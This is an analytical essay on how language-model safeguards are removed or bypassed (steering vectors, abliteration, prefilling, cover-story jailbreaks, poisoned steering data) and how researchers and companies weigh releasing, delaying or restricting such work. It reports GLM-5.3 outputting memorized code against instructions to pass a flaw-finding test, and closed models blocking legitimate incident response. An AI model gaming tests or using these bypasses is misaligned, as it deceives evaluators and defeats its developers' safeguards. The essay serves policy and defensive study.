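Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors and tested whether vectors worked better when the examples with and without a behavior were further apart. The correlation was practically zero (−0.045), which counts against the simplest version of the paradox. But they compared different behaviors in one model, whereas the paradox concerns the same behavior in better- and worse-aligned models. They also describe their measure of separation once as a difference in activations and once as a difference in how strongly the examples express the behavior.

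The study by Li and colleagues provides some support for the paradox. Within the Qwen family, the larger models had lower attack success rates before steering, but steering changed them more, and their results depended more strongly on a vector's overlap with refusal. However, larger models aren't necessarily better aligned, and steering may have changed them more because their low starting rates had more room to rise.

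Other results count against the idea that careful training makes reversal easier. In Goyal and Daumé's table, Llama 3.2 3B resisted jailbreaks best before steering, and even after steering it resisted them better than the other three models did unsteered. In Arditi and colleagues' tests with no system prompt, abliteration worked less often on average on the carefully trained Llama 2 models than on Qwen.

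The evidence therefore shows that people can reverse a model's alignment, but not that better alignment makes this easier. Even if better alignment did make this easier, developers would have little reason to align their models less, because attackers don't need a steering vector to get harmful answers from a model that already gives them.

West and Aydin also describe a version of the paradox that doesn't require access to a model's internals. ChatGPT refused to rewrite a neutral sentence to justify Russia's attack on Ukraine, but it readily rewrote a justification as a neutral sentence. Someone could collect many such pairs, swap the order, and train a small model to turn neutral text into propaganda. The link to better alignment is more plausible here, because a model that corrects slanted text more faithfully also produces better training data. But stripped models can now write the propaganda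 directly, so this method probably gives attackers little extra help.

### What the authors released

Most of these researchers acknowledge that others could misuse their work, but they drew different conclusions about what to publish.

Goyal and Daumé published their code and data but withheld the finished vectors and settings that could weaken a model. This offers very little protection because anyone with a suitable graphics card can repeat their work. They computed each vector from 256 training examples and used 100 more to choose among five strengths. The abliteration tool DECCP does a similar job in minutes. Withholding the vectors stops only people who can apply a vector but can't run the code that makes one, and those people can download a stripped model instead. It also hardly hinders other researchers, so there was little reason not to do it.

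Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, are more cautious about releasing finished files. Their adapter is a small weight change, computed from a safety direction, that strengthens refusal and that a company can attach or remove. They warn that someone could reverse its sign to weaken refusal. They call such directions "controlled artifacts" and plan to release them in stages after a misuse review. A ready-made adapter is more convenient for an attacker than a method, because one file fits many models with the same base. But Han and Takahashi also plan to publish the program that computes the adapters, and one of the models they tested is an abliterated copy of Llama 3.2 1B that anyone can download. Controlling the adapters would give more protection if they depended on private data or on a model whose refusals nobody had removed yet.

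Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) make the third argument in *A Coin Flip Per Token*. They found that steering a random half of the words in Llama 3.1 8B's answers reduces toxic language over 95 percent as much as steering every word. They concede that someone could reverse the steering vector's sign to produce toxic text, but argue that the method enables no new attacks on closed, hosted systems because it requires access to the model's activations.

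That is right for a chatbot that accepts only messages. It doesn't cover services like Goodfire's, where customers could steer a hosted model, or open-weight models, whose users already have the activations. It also doesn't cover a company whose steering of its own model makes ordinary jailbreaks more effective. Eshraghi and colleagues had a better reason to publish, because steering fewer words gives an attacker almost nothing that full steering didn't.

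Korznikov and colleagues promised to publish all their code, including the code for combining random vectors, once a journal or conference accepted the paper. Of all these releases, theirs comes closest to a packaged attack. Withholding the code would have given a steering service little extra time, since the paper explains the method in a few sentences and a programmer could rewrite the code in an afternoon. A warning before publication to the few companies that offered steering would have been more useful, because they could have restricted their interfaces.

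### Defensive uses

Steering can repair a model as well as damage it. Han and Takahashi used it to counter the accidental loss of safeguards during ordinary fine-tuning, a problem *The Safety Gap Toolkit* also found. They computed a direction once from the official chat model and used it to patch other people's versions without retraining them. Across eight versions of Llama 3.2 1B, the average safety score rose from 50.9 to 59.3, above the official model's 55.8.

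The patch had worse side effects on larger models. On Qwen 3.5 27B, safety rose by 5.6 points, but willingness to answer harmless requests fell by 7.6. The scores are also uncertain. The three AI judges all agreed on only 22 percent of answers, and using a single judge could turn some safety gains into losses. Han and Takahashi did not test the patch against attackers who adapt to it.

This kind of patch helps a company that wants to restore its safeguards, but an attacker running a private copy of the model can leave it off.

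### When a hosted service could offer steering

Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, a hosted service can restrict what its customers do to the activations. The most important restriction is to refuse vectors that customers supply, because customers who can submit any vector can search for harmful ones by trial and error, as Korznikov and colleagues did.

Vectors made by third parties carry a different risk. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) describes how a malicious contributor could poison a shared set of examples. A company that used those examples to compute a vector for bullet points, for instance, would get one that also suppresses refusal, so the service should compute its vectors itself from data it has checked. Measuring a vector's overlap with the refusal direction is an easy first test, but a vector that passes can still do damage.

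Offering only harmless-sounding features is not enough either, since "brand identity" could have been one of them. Korznikov and colleagues consider it infeasible to screen every feature, because a feature that makes a model comply with one harmful request often fails to do so with another. That objection is fair for a service that lets customers combine thousands of features at any strength, but a service with a few dozen fixed settings could test each one thoroughly. The tests should include jailbreaks as well as plain requests, and Xiong and colleagues advise repeating them whenever the vector, its strength or the layers it acts on change. In their preliminary tests, a vector computed from a mixture of harmless and harmful requests preserved more of the model's safeguards than one computed from harmless requests alone.

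The service should keep its other safeguards too. A separate filter that reads the finished answers should still work, because the vector doesn't change the filter's activations. None of these studies tested this, however. Account monitoring should also help, since a customer who tries hundreds of vectors on the same request for bomb-making instructions is easy to notice.

For many purposes, a company could simply let customers write a system prompt. Bas and Novak compared steering with prompting on Llama 3.1 8B. For personas such as a pirate or an athlete, prompting scored 88.7 out of 100 and steering 67.1. For personality traits, steering scored only 2.9 points higher than prompting.

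## GLM-5.3 and the use of stripped models

Most of the models stripped in the experiments above were small, and a weak model is of limited use to an attacker even if it never refuses. GLM-5.3, released in August 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), is a stronger candidate for misuse. People posted modified copies within days, a company in California sells access to one, and outside researchers have tested the model with and without its refusals.

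### From announcement to stripped copies

Z.ai released GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, in June. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. In hacking, it was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits.

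Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. During that time, only selected security partners would get access, in controlled environments. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as the reason for such a delay.

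The new skill came entirely from additional training. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that its hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Axios reports that Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find flaws by letting it practice in controlled environments. The two accounts are compatible if Z.ai wanted an improvement and got a bigger one than it planned. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so another well-funded group could in principle have trained it further in the same way.

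Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights, and Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people changed or used the model after its release.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights under the MIT license, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The license lets anyone modify, republish or sell the model, so stripping GLM-5.3 and selling the result doesn't break Z.ai's terms. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, reports that modified versions were online within days. A good stripped copy of Llama 3 70B took 20 days to appear in 2024, but nobody seems to have checked whether the first modified copies of GLM-5.3 were any good.

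| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 16 | Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 |
| August 14 | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and delays its weights |
| About August 28 | Z.ai releases the weights, and modified copies follow within days |
| September 17 | CAISI publishes its assessment of GLM-5.3 |
| September 29 | Anthropic publishes its own tests |
| October 23 | The company Abliteration launches a cheaper model without refusals |
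| October 30 | Japan's AI Safety Institute publishes its evaluation of GLM-5.3 |

### How good is it at hacking?

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered that model too dangerous for a general release and gave it only to selected defenders, through a program called Project Glasswing. Vonk summarizes the scores:

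| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits for known bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine (ExploitBench) | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
| Full hijacking of open-source programs, 100 tasks | 4% | 6% |

The two models scored 12.2% and 13.7% on ExploitBench. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.3 points, so the 1.5-point gap could easily be due to chance. The models also had too few successes on the second test to rank them, but they did better than GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which both scored zero.

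Anthropic's researchers also tried the model on realistic tasks. One researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the bugs to the browser's maintainer. In another session, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known Chrome bug into a working chain of exploits in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. Running the model for that session would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. But the supervisors were professional security researchers, and a novice might not have known what to ask for or when the model had gone wrong.

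Anthropic sells a competing product, and as Vonk points out, its report criticizes a cheap rival and supports the company's choice to keep weights private. In June, Anthropic argued that the jailbreak behind Fable 5's suspension gave attackers almost nothing new. In September, it argued that an open-weight rival significantly increased what attackers could do. Both claims suited the company, though both may be correct because they concern different abilities.

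CAISI's assessment is therefore a useful check. CAISI called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" but put it about four months behind the best US models. The scores that Vonk quotes from the assessment look much less alarming than Anthropic's comparison. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 61.1 percent and the best US model scored 100. On another test, ExploitGym, the scores were 9.4 and 44.4.

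Part of the difference comes from counting. CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave partial credit, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits and treated each attempt separately. A model that succeeds on 12.2 percent of independent attempts would succeed at least once in three tries

1 − (1 − 0.122)³ = 0.32

or 32 percent of the time, and partial credit could account for much of the rest. The two organizations also chose different rivals. Anthropic used a model it had announced in the spring, and CAISI used the best US score available in September. A model that roughly equals Mythos Preview about four months after its announcement is about four months behind, so the two assessments mostly agree.

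Other estimates of the gap are a little wider. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on an index kept by the research group Epoch AI, with a score that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model four to seven months behind, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

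These comparisons leave out the safeguards on the closed models. CAISI says in its report on Kimi K3, another Chinese model, that it tests US closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The public versions have those safeguards on, so an attacker can't buy the version that scored 100 percent. For someone whose requests the closed models refuse, GLM-5.3 may be the best model available, even though it is months behind.

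Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). Z.ai, the model's developer, makes the same claim in its model card.

There is more reason to doubt scores for finding flaws than scores for exploiting them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests in which the security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed the original code from memory, which can make a planted change easy to spot. It repeatedly output memorized code even when the researchers forbade it. Z.ai's best-known result, 84.5 percent on the benchmark CyberGym, also concerns known flaws in real software,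 so memory may have helped there too. Memory wouldn't help with undiscovered bugs, but Anthropic's browser session did uncover some of those.

### What abliteration added

Fasano and colleagues tested three ways to get around GLM-5.3's refusals in a simulated environment, running each variant 50 times. The last column shows whether the same technique works on Claude through Anthropic's paid API.

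| Technique | GLM-5.3 complied | Claude through its paid connection |
|---|---|---|
| Cover story | 64% | refused |
| Prefilling | 92% | not possible |
| Abliteration | 100% | not possible |

Prefilling means writing the beginning of the model's response for it. Anthropic's interface doesn't allow this, and abliteration requires the weights, so only the first row compares how well the two companies trained their models to refuse. The other two rows compare what each company lets its users control. If Anthropic published Claude's weights, people could try both techniques on Claude.

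The cover story needs no technical skill, and an attacker whose first try fails can ask again. If each attempt succeeds 64 percent of the time independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

two attempts: 1 − 0.36² = 87%

three attempts: 1 − 0.36³ = 95%

So abliteration saves a patient attacker a few retries in this kind of scenario. Real attempts are probably less independent than in this scenario, because a model that refuses one version of a request for a good reason is likely to refuse other versions too.

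Irregular's other results suggest that an attacker may not need the retries. Its researchers tested the unmodified GLM-5.3 on thirteen simulated attacks that required several dependent steps, such as getting into one machine and using it to reach others. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, which was Irregular's best result for any open-weight model. The model was limited in these tests by its ability, which removing refusals doesn't improve.

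Abliteration makes a much larger difference when the request is openly harmful. The original GLM-5.3 refused more than 90 percent of such requests, and after Anthropic's edit it refused 2 to 12 percent, with no loss on science questions. The 100 percent in the table comes from a separate test using simulated scenarios. A request to break into a network can pass as a security test, but some requests about weapons have no equally ordinary excuse, so stripping probably matters more outside hacking. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked some sensitive biological questions, though fewer than US models did, so stripping still had some refusals to remove in that field.

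Stripping a model of this size costs far more than the method's reputation suggests. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues estimated that stripping a 70-billion-parameter model would cost less than $5. Anthropic used about 2,200 GPU-hours, or roughly $4,400, and estimated that a team that had done it before would need about 600 GPU-hours, or $1,200.

But only one person has to pay the $4,400 to make a stripped copy, which works out to $4.40 per person if a thousand people download it. Free copies were online within days, so attackers had little reason to pay for their own unless the free ones were poor or the attackers didn't trust a stranger's file.

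For hacking, Z.ai's release of the weights gave attackers much more than the published research on removing refusals did. Even if nobody had discovered abliteration, an attacker could still have used GLM-5.3 with a cover story. Fasano and colleagues blame the model's "lax safeguards" for increasing what attackers can do, but stricter refusal training would have helped only against people who relied on cover stories or plain requests, because anyone able to download and run a stripped copy would have avoided the refusals.

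### What defenders did with the same models

In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. The Stack reports that the company's security team first tried to investigate with US models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyze more than 17,000 log entries that the intruder had left.

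Z.ai used this kind of need to justify releasing GLM-5.3. According to Baptista and Chen, it argued that advanced defensive tools should be available to small security teams and open-source developers, not only to the customers of a few closed-model companies. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. It claims that its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel. But finding a flaw protects people only after someone fixes it, and the figure doesn't show how many have been patched.

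Hugging Face's team used Z.ai's original model, not a stripped copy. The original was permissive enough for a defender too, so this case supports publishing capable weights more than it supports removing whatever refusals they have.

### Selling access to a stripped model

Vonk notes that GLM-5.3's weights come in 141 files and need data-center hardware, so few of the people who can download a stripped copy can run it at home. The rest can rent the hardware, which takes some skill, or pay someone else to run the model.

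Abliteration, a Palo Alto company named after the technique, sells this service. Wright reports that it calls its product "unrestricted AI" and offers a model based on GLM-5.3. On October 23, two days after the PHP patch, it added a cheaper model, which it described as its version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The company names "product owners and defenders" as its customers and advertises its larger model for offensive security work and testing AI agents, which other models refuse to do.

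Some of those customers surely exist. Wright mentions widespread complaints that leading models mistake harmless requests for dangerous ones, and Hugging Face's experience in July supports those complaints. But the company's description of its customers is advertising, and a criminal could claim to fit it. Wright also cites a TechCrunch test from September in which Abliteration's AI agreed to write code for stealing passwords saved in Chrome and to help cultivate a dangerous pathogen. The test shows that the service isn't limited to security work, but it doesn't establish whether the code ran or the pathogen instructions were correct.

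Paid access most helps people who couldn't rent a server and run a very large model on it themselves, because they now need only an account. For the security work that Abliteration advertises, though, they could also have used GLM-5.3 or DeepSeek's own models with a cover story, so Abliteration's versions add little beyond removing the need for one.

Buying access also carries a risk for a criminal, because the police can investigate the customers and payments of a company with a known address, and a court could order the company to stop. Abliteration promises not to keep users' prompts or the model's answers, which protects a defender's confidential data but would also leave investigators with little to examine. The company could still refuse particular requests or check who its customers are without keeping their conversations, but nobody can do either for a model running on a private machine.

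Websites that host the files have less control. Hugging Face evidently doesn't ban stripped models as a class, since a search in September found more than 8,000 with "abliterated" in their names. If it removed them, people who had already downloaded a copy could post it elsewhere, and GLM-5.3's license would allow this. Removal would still inconvenience newcomers, who tend to use the best-known site and the most popular file. It would affect very large models most, because few other sites will host so much data for free.

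### The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark

Hacking is the best-measured kind of misuse because testers can check whether an exploit works. Help with terrorism is harder to score. In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorists' use of the internet, published the results of a pilot test called the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. The group gave prompts to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and graded nearly 2,500 responses. The pilot covered 26 of the 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism that the group had listed.

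Two of the 27 were stripped models that other people had made and posted on popular sites. One complied with 89 percent of the requests and the other with all of them. Across all the models, 57 percent of responses were full refusals. Another 15 percent began with a warning or refusal but then supplied the content.

The models complied 17 percent of the time when a request openly mentioned causing harm, and 42 percent of the time when the same request came from someone claiming to be a researcher. A stripped model is therefore more than twice as likely to comply as a typical model given a simple pretext. That comparison overstates what stripping adds for a determined person, because the pilot asked each question once, without a jailbreak or a follow-up. Someone with more patience could rephrase the question or try another model.

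The models refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives but complied with about two thirds of those about operational security, planning with AI agents, and autonomous operations. Removing a model's refusals therefore makes more difference for requests about explosives.

Tech Against Terrorism tried to measure uplift as well as compliance. For each prompt, an AI agent ran equivalent web searches and collected what a competent person could have found in a similar time, and the graders compared this with the model's answer. About a third of all responses gave meaningful help beyond what a search would provide. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 models produced at least one answer that went beyond public information, and nine gave detailed procedures that the graders considered accurate. Even if the 15 include both stripped models, the other 13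 had their safeguards intact.

Comparing answers with a search improves on benchmarks that only count refusals. The results are less certain for individual models, since 2,500 responses is only about 90 per model, and one bad answer was enough to put a model among the 15. Experts can also judge a written procedure correct without knowing whether a beginner could carry it out.

Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, thinks that looking for one decisive recipe misses much of the danger. A model that withholds the recipe may still help someone choose a target, correct a misunderstanding, or overcome doubts, and these small contributions add up over a long conversation. This is plausible for people who radicalize alone, but the pilot used single questions, so it couldn't test this.

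### Has anyone used a stripped model in an attack?

Tech Against Terrorism also keeps a list of real plots and attacks in which AI gave practical assistance. By July 2026 it included more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths. These totals don't separate stripped models from ordinary ones. They also don't show how many of the deaths would have occurred without AI, since a person may ask a chatbot about a plan and then carry it out without using the answer.

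The better-documented cyberattacks mostly seem to have involved models that nobody had stripped. ARTEX's users relied heavily on ordinary DeepSeek models. Axios connects the break-in at Hugging Face to OpenAI's models, which are closed. It also mentions that researchers at the company Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, but an open-source agent can run on any model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) opens with a September revelation that somebody had used Claude, another closed model, in ways that could support work on biological weapons.

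None of these reports identifies a stripped model. Earlier research found malicious services built on uncensored models. That is some evidence of criminal use and of a market, but it doesn't connect a particular model to a particular victim.

The absence of confirmed cases is weaker evidence against misuse than it would be for Cobalt Strike or ARTEX. Anthropic and OpenAI can see what their customers do and so can discover misuse, which is why reports of AI misuse involve hosted models more often. When an attacker runs a stripped model on a private computer, investigators would usually have to obtain the computer to identify the model.

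The ARTEX installations are valuable because analysts could see which models the attackers had connected. In that sample, the attackers usually chose a cheap model that complied when given a pretext. Apruzzese and colleagues' rule that attackers use the cheapest method that works predicts this choice. It also predicts that attackers would switch to stripped models if ordinary ones began to refuse.

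Skeptics in terrorism research similarly argue that generative AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do, that many of the feared uses are still hypothetical, and that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, simple and easy to adapt. Hadley agrees with most of this but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that a stripped model on one's own hardware is exactly the kind of technology terrorists prefer, with the added advantage that no company can monitor or cut off its user.

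His reply works better for some models than for others. A small stripped model is cheap, private and easy to run, but it is also the least likely to provide information its user couldn't find elsewhere. GLM-5.3 is more capable, but running it privately takes expensive hardware or a rented server, and a user who buys access instead again depends on a company that could monitor them or cut them off. At present, an attacker has to give up some capability, some privacy or a good deal of money. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash and its $20 Chrome exploit suggest that this choice may soon become easier.

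For organized criminals, the cost of hardware is a smaller obstacle. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, so a private AI that helps with many tasks could change it deeply. People could direct teams of hacking agents through a whole intrusion, from the first break-in to spreading across the victim's network, with little work of their own. Saxe wrote this about GLM-5.2, before its more capable successor came out.

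Fasano and colleagues also think it likely that both governments and other groups will use models like GLM-5.3 in damaging attacks. The forecast is reasonable given what the model can do, but such an attack could succeed with Z.ai's official weights. To find out whether stripping made a difference, investigators who seize an attacker's computer would need to record which version of the model was on it and test whether the original would have refused the same requests.

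## Decisions to withhold, delay or restrict

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. Other developers and researchers have kept work private for months, and some have never published all of it.

| Decision | What stayed private | Who had access anyway | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) | the larger versions of the model | four research partners | nine months |
| Anthropic's many-shot jailbreaking (2024) | the whole technique | other developers and some academics | until publication |
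| UK AI Security Institute's automated attack (2026) | code, attack strings, some details | the two affected companies saw the results early | no end date |
| MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark (2026) | prompts, code, detailed results | approved auditors and researchers | no end date for most of it |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | the model | selected defenders | a similar open-weight model came out after nearly five months |

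### GPT-2, released in stages

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually coherent text, but published only a small version. The company worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) calls this approach staged release, which leaves time between releases to study risks and benefits as the models get larger.

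The first version of GPT-2 that OpenAI released had 124 million parameters. OpenAI released one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Four research organizations studied the full model before its release. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible the models' writing was, and the three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. OpenAI took the small increase between the last two scores as a reason to release the full model. Another partner, at the Middlebury Institute, showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda.

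OpenAI also used the time to build a detector, which recognized about 95 percent of the full model's text. Even so, most of its alarms could be false if machine-written text were rare. If 100 of 10,000 articles were machine-written and the detector wrongly flagged 5 percent of the others, it would catch 95 machine-written articles but also flag 495 human ones, so only 16 percent of its alarms would be correct. If it were right 99.9 percent of the time on both kinds, which is about the minimum OpenAI thought a working system would need, 91 percent would be correct. So after nine months there was still no dependable defense against the misuse that had worried the company.

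OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse during those months, but this doesn't show that the delay prevented any, because a version that people found almost as convincing had been public since August.

Other organizations could also build a model like GPT-2. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it, and Nvidia had trained a model of the same type more than five times as large. None of them had published a full-size copy by then, and two other teams had adopted staged release, so a voluntary norm held for about half a year. But larger models from other developers were public before November. OpenAI still kept to its schedule, mainly to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

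According to *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), many language researchers disliked the experiment from the start. They said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was looking for publicity.

Clark (2024), who took part in the decision to withhold GPT-2, writes in *Import AI 375* that OpenAI predicted the right misuses but got the timing wrong. Most of them came years later, with much better models and chat interfaces that anyone could use. OpenAI had imagined an attacker as skilled and well funded as itself, and few such attackers exist. Clark also suspects that withholding the model led more people to copy it, because they wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. That is a guess, since nobody knows how many copies an ordinary release would have inspired.

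Clark's last argument is about price. Doubling the available estimates to be cautious, he arrives at $100,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019 and $500 in 2024, and concludes that nobody can control a technology that gets so much cheaper in five years. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, puts the 2024 price at only about $20. This is a strong argument against trying to withhold a model forever, but OpenAI was trying to do so for nine months. If the price fell at a steady rate from $100,000 to $500 over 60 months, then after nine months it was

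$100,000 × (500 / 100,000)^(9/60) ≈ $45,000

A spammer would still have needed the money to train a model and people who knew how. The delay probably kept the full model from spammers for a while, but not long enough for anyone to work out what to do about machine-written text.

### Telling the companies first

A short delay in publication is more useful for jailbreaks of hosted models, because the company can change its filters before the public learns of the flaw.

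In April 2024, Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* described an attack that worked on the company's models and its competitors'. Anthropic had already briefed other developers and academics in confidence and added safeguards to its systems. One safeguard, which checks and modifies prompts before they reach the model, cut the attack's success rate from 61 to 2 percent in one test. Extra refusal training only made the attack take more effort.

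Anthropic then published the technique in full and gave four reasons. It wanted more researchers to work on a fix, and it wanted developers to get used to sharing such findings. It also said the attack was so simple that others would probably find it soon, if they hadn't already. Finally, it said models were not yet capable enough for a jailbreak to be catastrophic, so it was better to learn about the problem early. The last reason was reasonable in 2024 but gets weaker as models become more capable. Anthropic reported only its own fixes, so it is unclear whether its competitors had finished theirs by publication.

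*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a 2026 paper from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports an automated attack on the filters that Anthropic and OpenAI use to screen dangerous requests. People had spent more than 3,700 hours attacking Anthropic's filter and had fully succeeded once. AISI informed both companies before publication, and both developed countermeasures. AISI published the general idea but withheld the attack strings, the code and some details of the algorithm.

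Withholding the code probably mattered here. The attack cost about $330 to run against one company and $210 against the other, so the price would deter few attackers. But a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help. Publishing the code would have saved a skilled attacker most of those weeks and given less skilled ones an attack they couldn't have built themselves. The protection may not last, because coding agents are getting better at turning a description into a working program, as the *Claudini* experiments showed.

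The attack also required hundreds of thousands of queries, many of which the filters flagged. AISI used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans, but a criminal with an ordinary account would probably lose it long before finishing. AISI therefore advises companies to look for suspicious patterns across many messages, since a filter that checks each message separately can't detect them.

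AISI can work this way because it has standing, voluntary arrangements with both companies, described in its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Safeguards seem to improve under this kind of pressure. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the time AISI needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, although it still broke every model it tested. Davies credits the developers' investment in engineering. Private reports from testers may have guided some of that investment, but the figures can't show how much.

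Researchers without such arrangements have to improvise. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a flaw that the researchers tried to report to three companies. They wrote to Anthropic's user-safety address in April and again in May, and emailed individual employees whose addresses they found on research papers. They used a web form to contact OpenAI, whose support staff passed the report on. To reach Google, they twice used the feedback function inside the Gemini chatbot.

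Other researchers don't report at all. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how safeguards hold up over long conversations, notified no company on the grounds that the general kinds of prompt it used were already well known. It withheld the exact prompts but offered them to researchers on request.

Withholding code and helping defenders are separate practices. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents that carry out hacking tasks. Half of the papers released their source code or prompts. Only eight disclosed a flaw to those affected, limited access to their materials, or gave defenders advice specific to language models. Four of those eight had released their code or prompts. Keeping code private without telling anyone about the flaw slows attackers a little but doesn't help defenders.

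### Benchmarks with private prompts

Public test prompts have helped people strip models, and some have leaked into the tools that the tests were supposed to measure. The industry consortium MLCommons tried the opposite approach in October 2026. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) compares how often a model answers safely with and without an attack:

resilience gap = share of safe answers without an attack − share of safe answers under attack

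MLCommons published each model's overall grade and the gap, in percentage points, between how often it answers safely under normal use and under attack. It also published its scoring rules and the measured error rate of its automatic judge. It kept the prompts, the attack code and the inner workings of the judge private, but approved auditors and researchers can examine them under controlled conditions.

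MLCommons says it keeps the prompts secret because attackers could use them and developers could train their models on them. The first reason is weaker for the eight models in this release, which are all open-weight, so an attacker could remove their refusals instead of looking for a prompt. But some of the prompts might also work on closed models. The second reason applies to every kind of model. A developer who trains on the published prompts gets a better score without necessarily making the model harder to jailbreak with new ones.

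The organization also withheld each model's results for each type of harm. It treated every decision to publish as irreversible and judged material by the worst harm it could realistically cause. For weapons of mass destruction, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than an average over all the models. But child-safety experts said that results for individual models would help organizations that respond to child sexual exploitation, so it plans to publish those results once it can give margins of error.

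At present the margins would be wide. Each type of harm has only 24 original requests, which MLCommons altered in many ways to produce the attacks. Many versions of the same request give less information than the same number of independent requests. If one treats the 24 originals as the real sample and a model answers 80 percent of them safely, the 95 percent margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 24) = 0.16

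or 16 percentage points in either direction. Errors by the automatic judge come on top of that. A table of detailed results would therefore have given attackers an unreliable guide to weak models, and it would have misled buyers too.

But a buyer such as a hospital can't learn from the published results how a particular model under attack handles questions about suicide, and it has to trust that MLCommons chose fair prompts. Until October, the only outside check of the attack code was a review by a member of the consortium.

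Tests of dangerous knowledge raise another problem because the correct answers may themselves be instructive. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* avoids this by measuring knowledge only with harmless questions. Harmless questions are harder to write for a test of practical laboratory skill, which is meant to measure the know-how that experts pick up from experience. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, cites a study by Götting and colleagues in which leading models had more of this know-how about viruses than 94 percent of expert virologists. An answer key for such questions would help an attacker more than AdvBench's list of harmful requests, so the case for restricting it is stronger.

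### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

*Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but did not offer it for sale. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organizations access so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model.

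The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that some of these partners soon got better at finding bugs. The US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of large banks to warn them. According to Fasano and colleagues, the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

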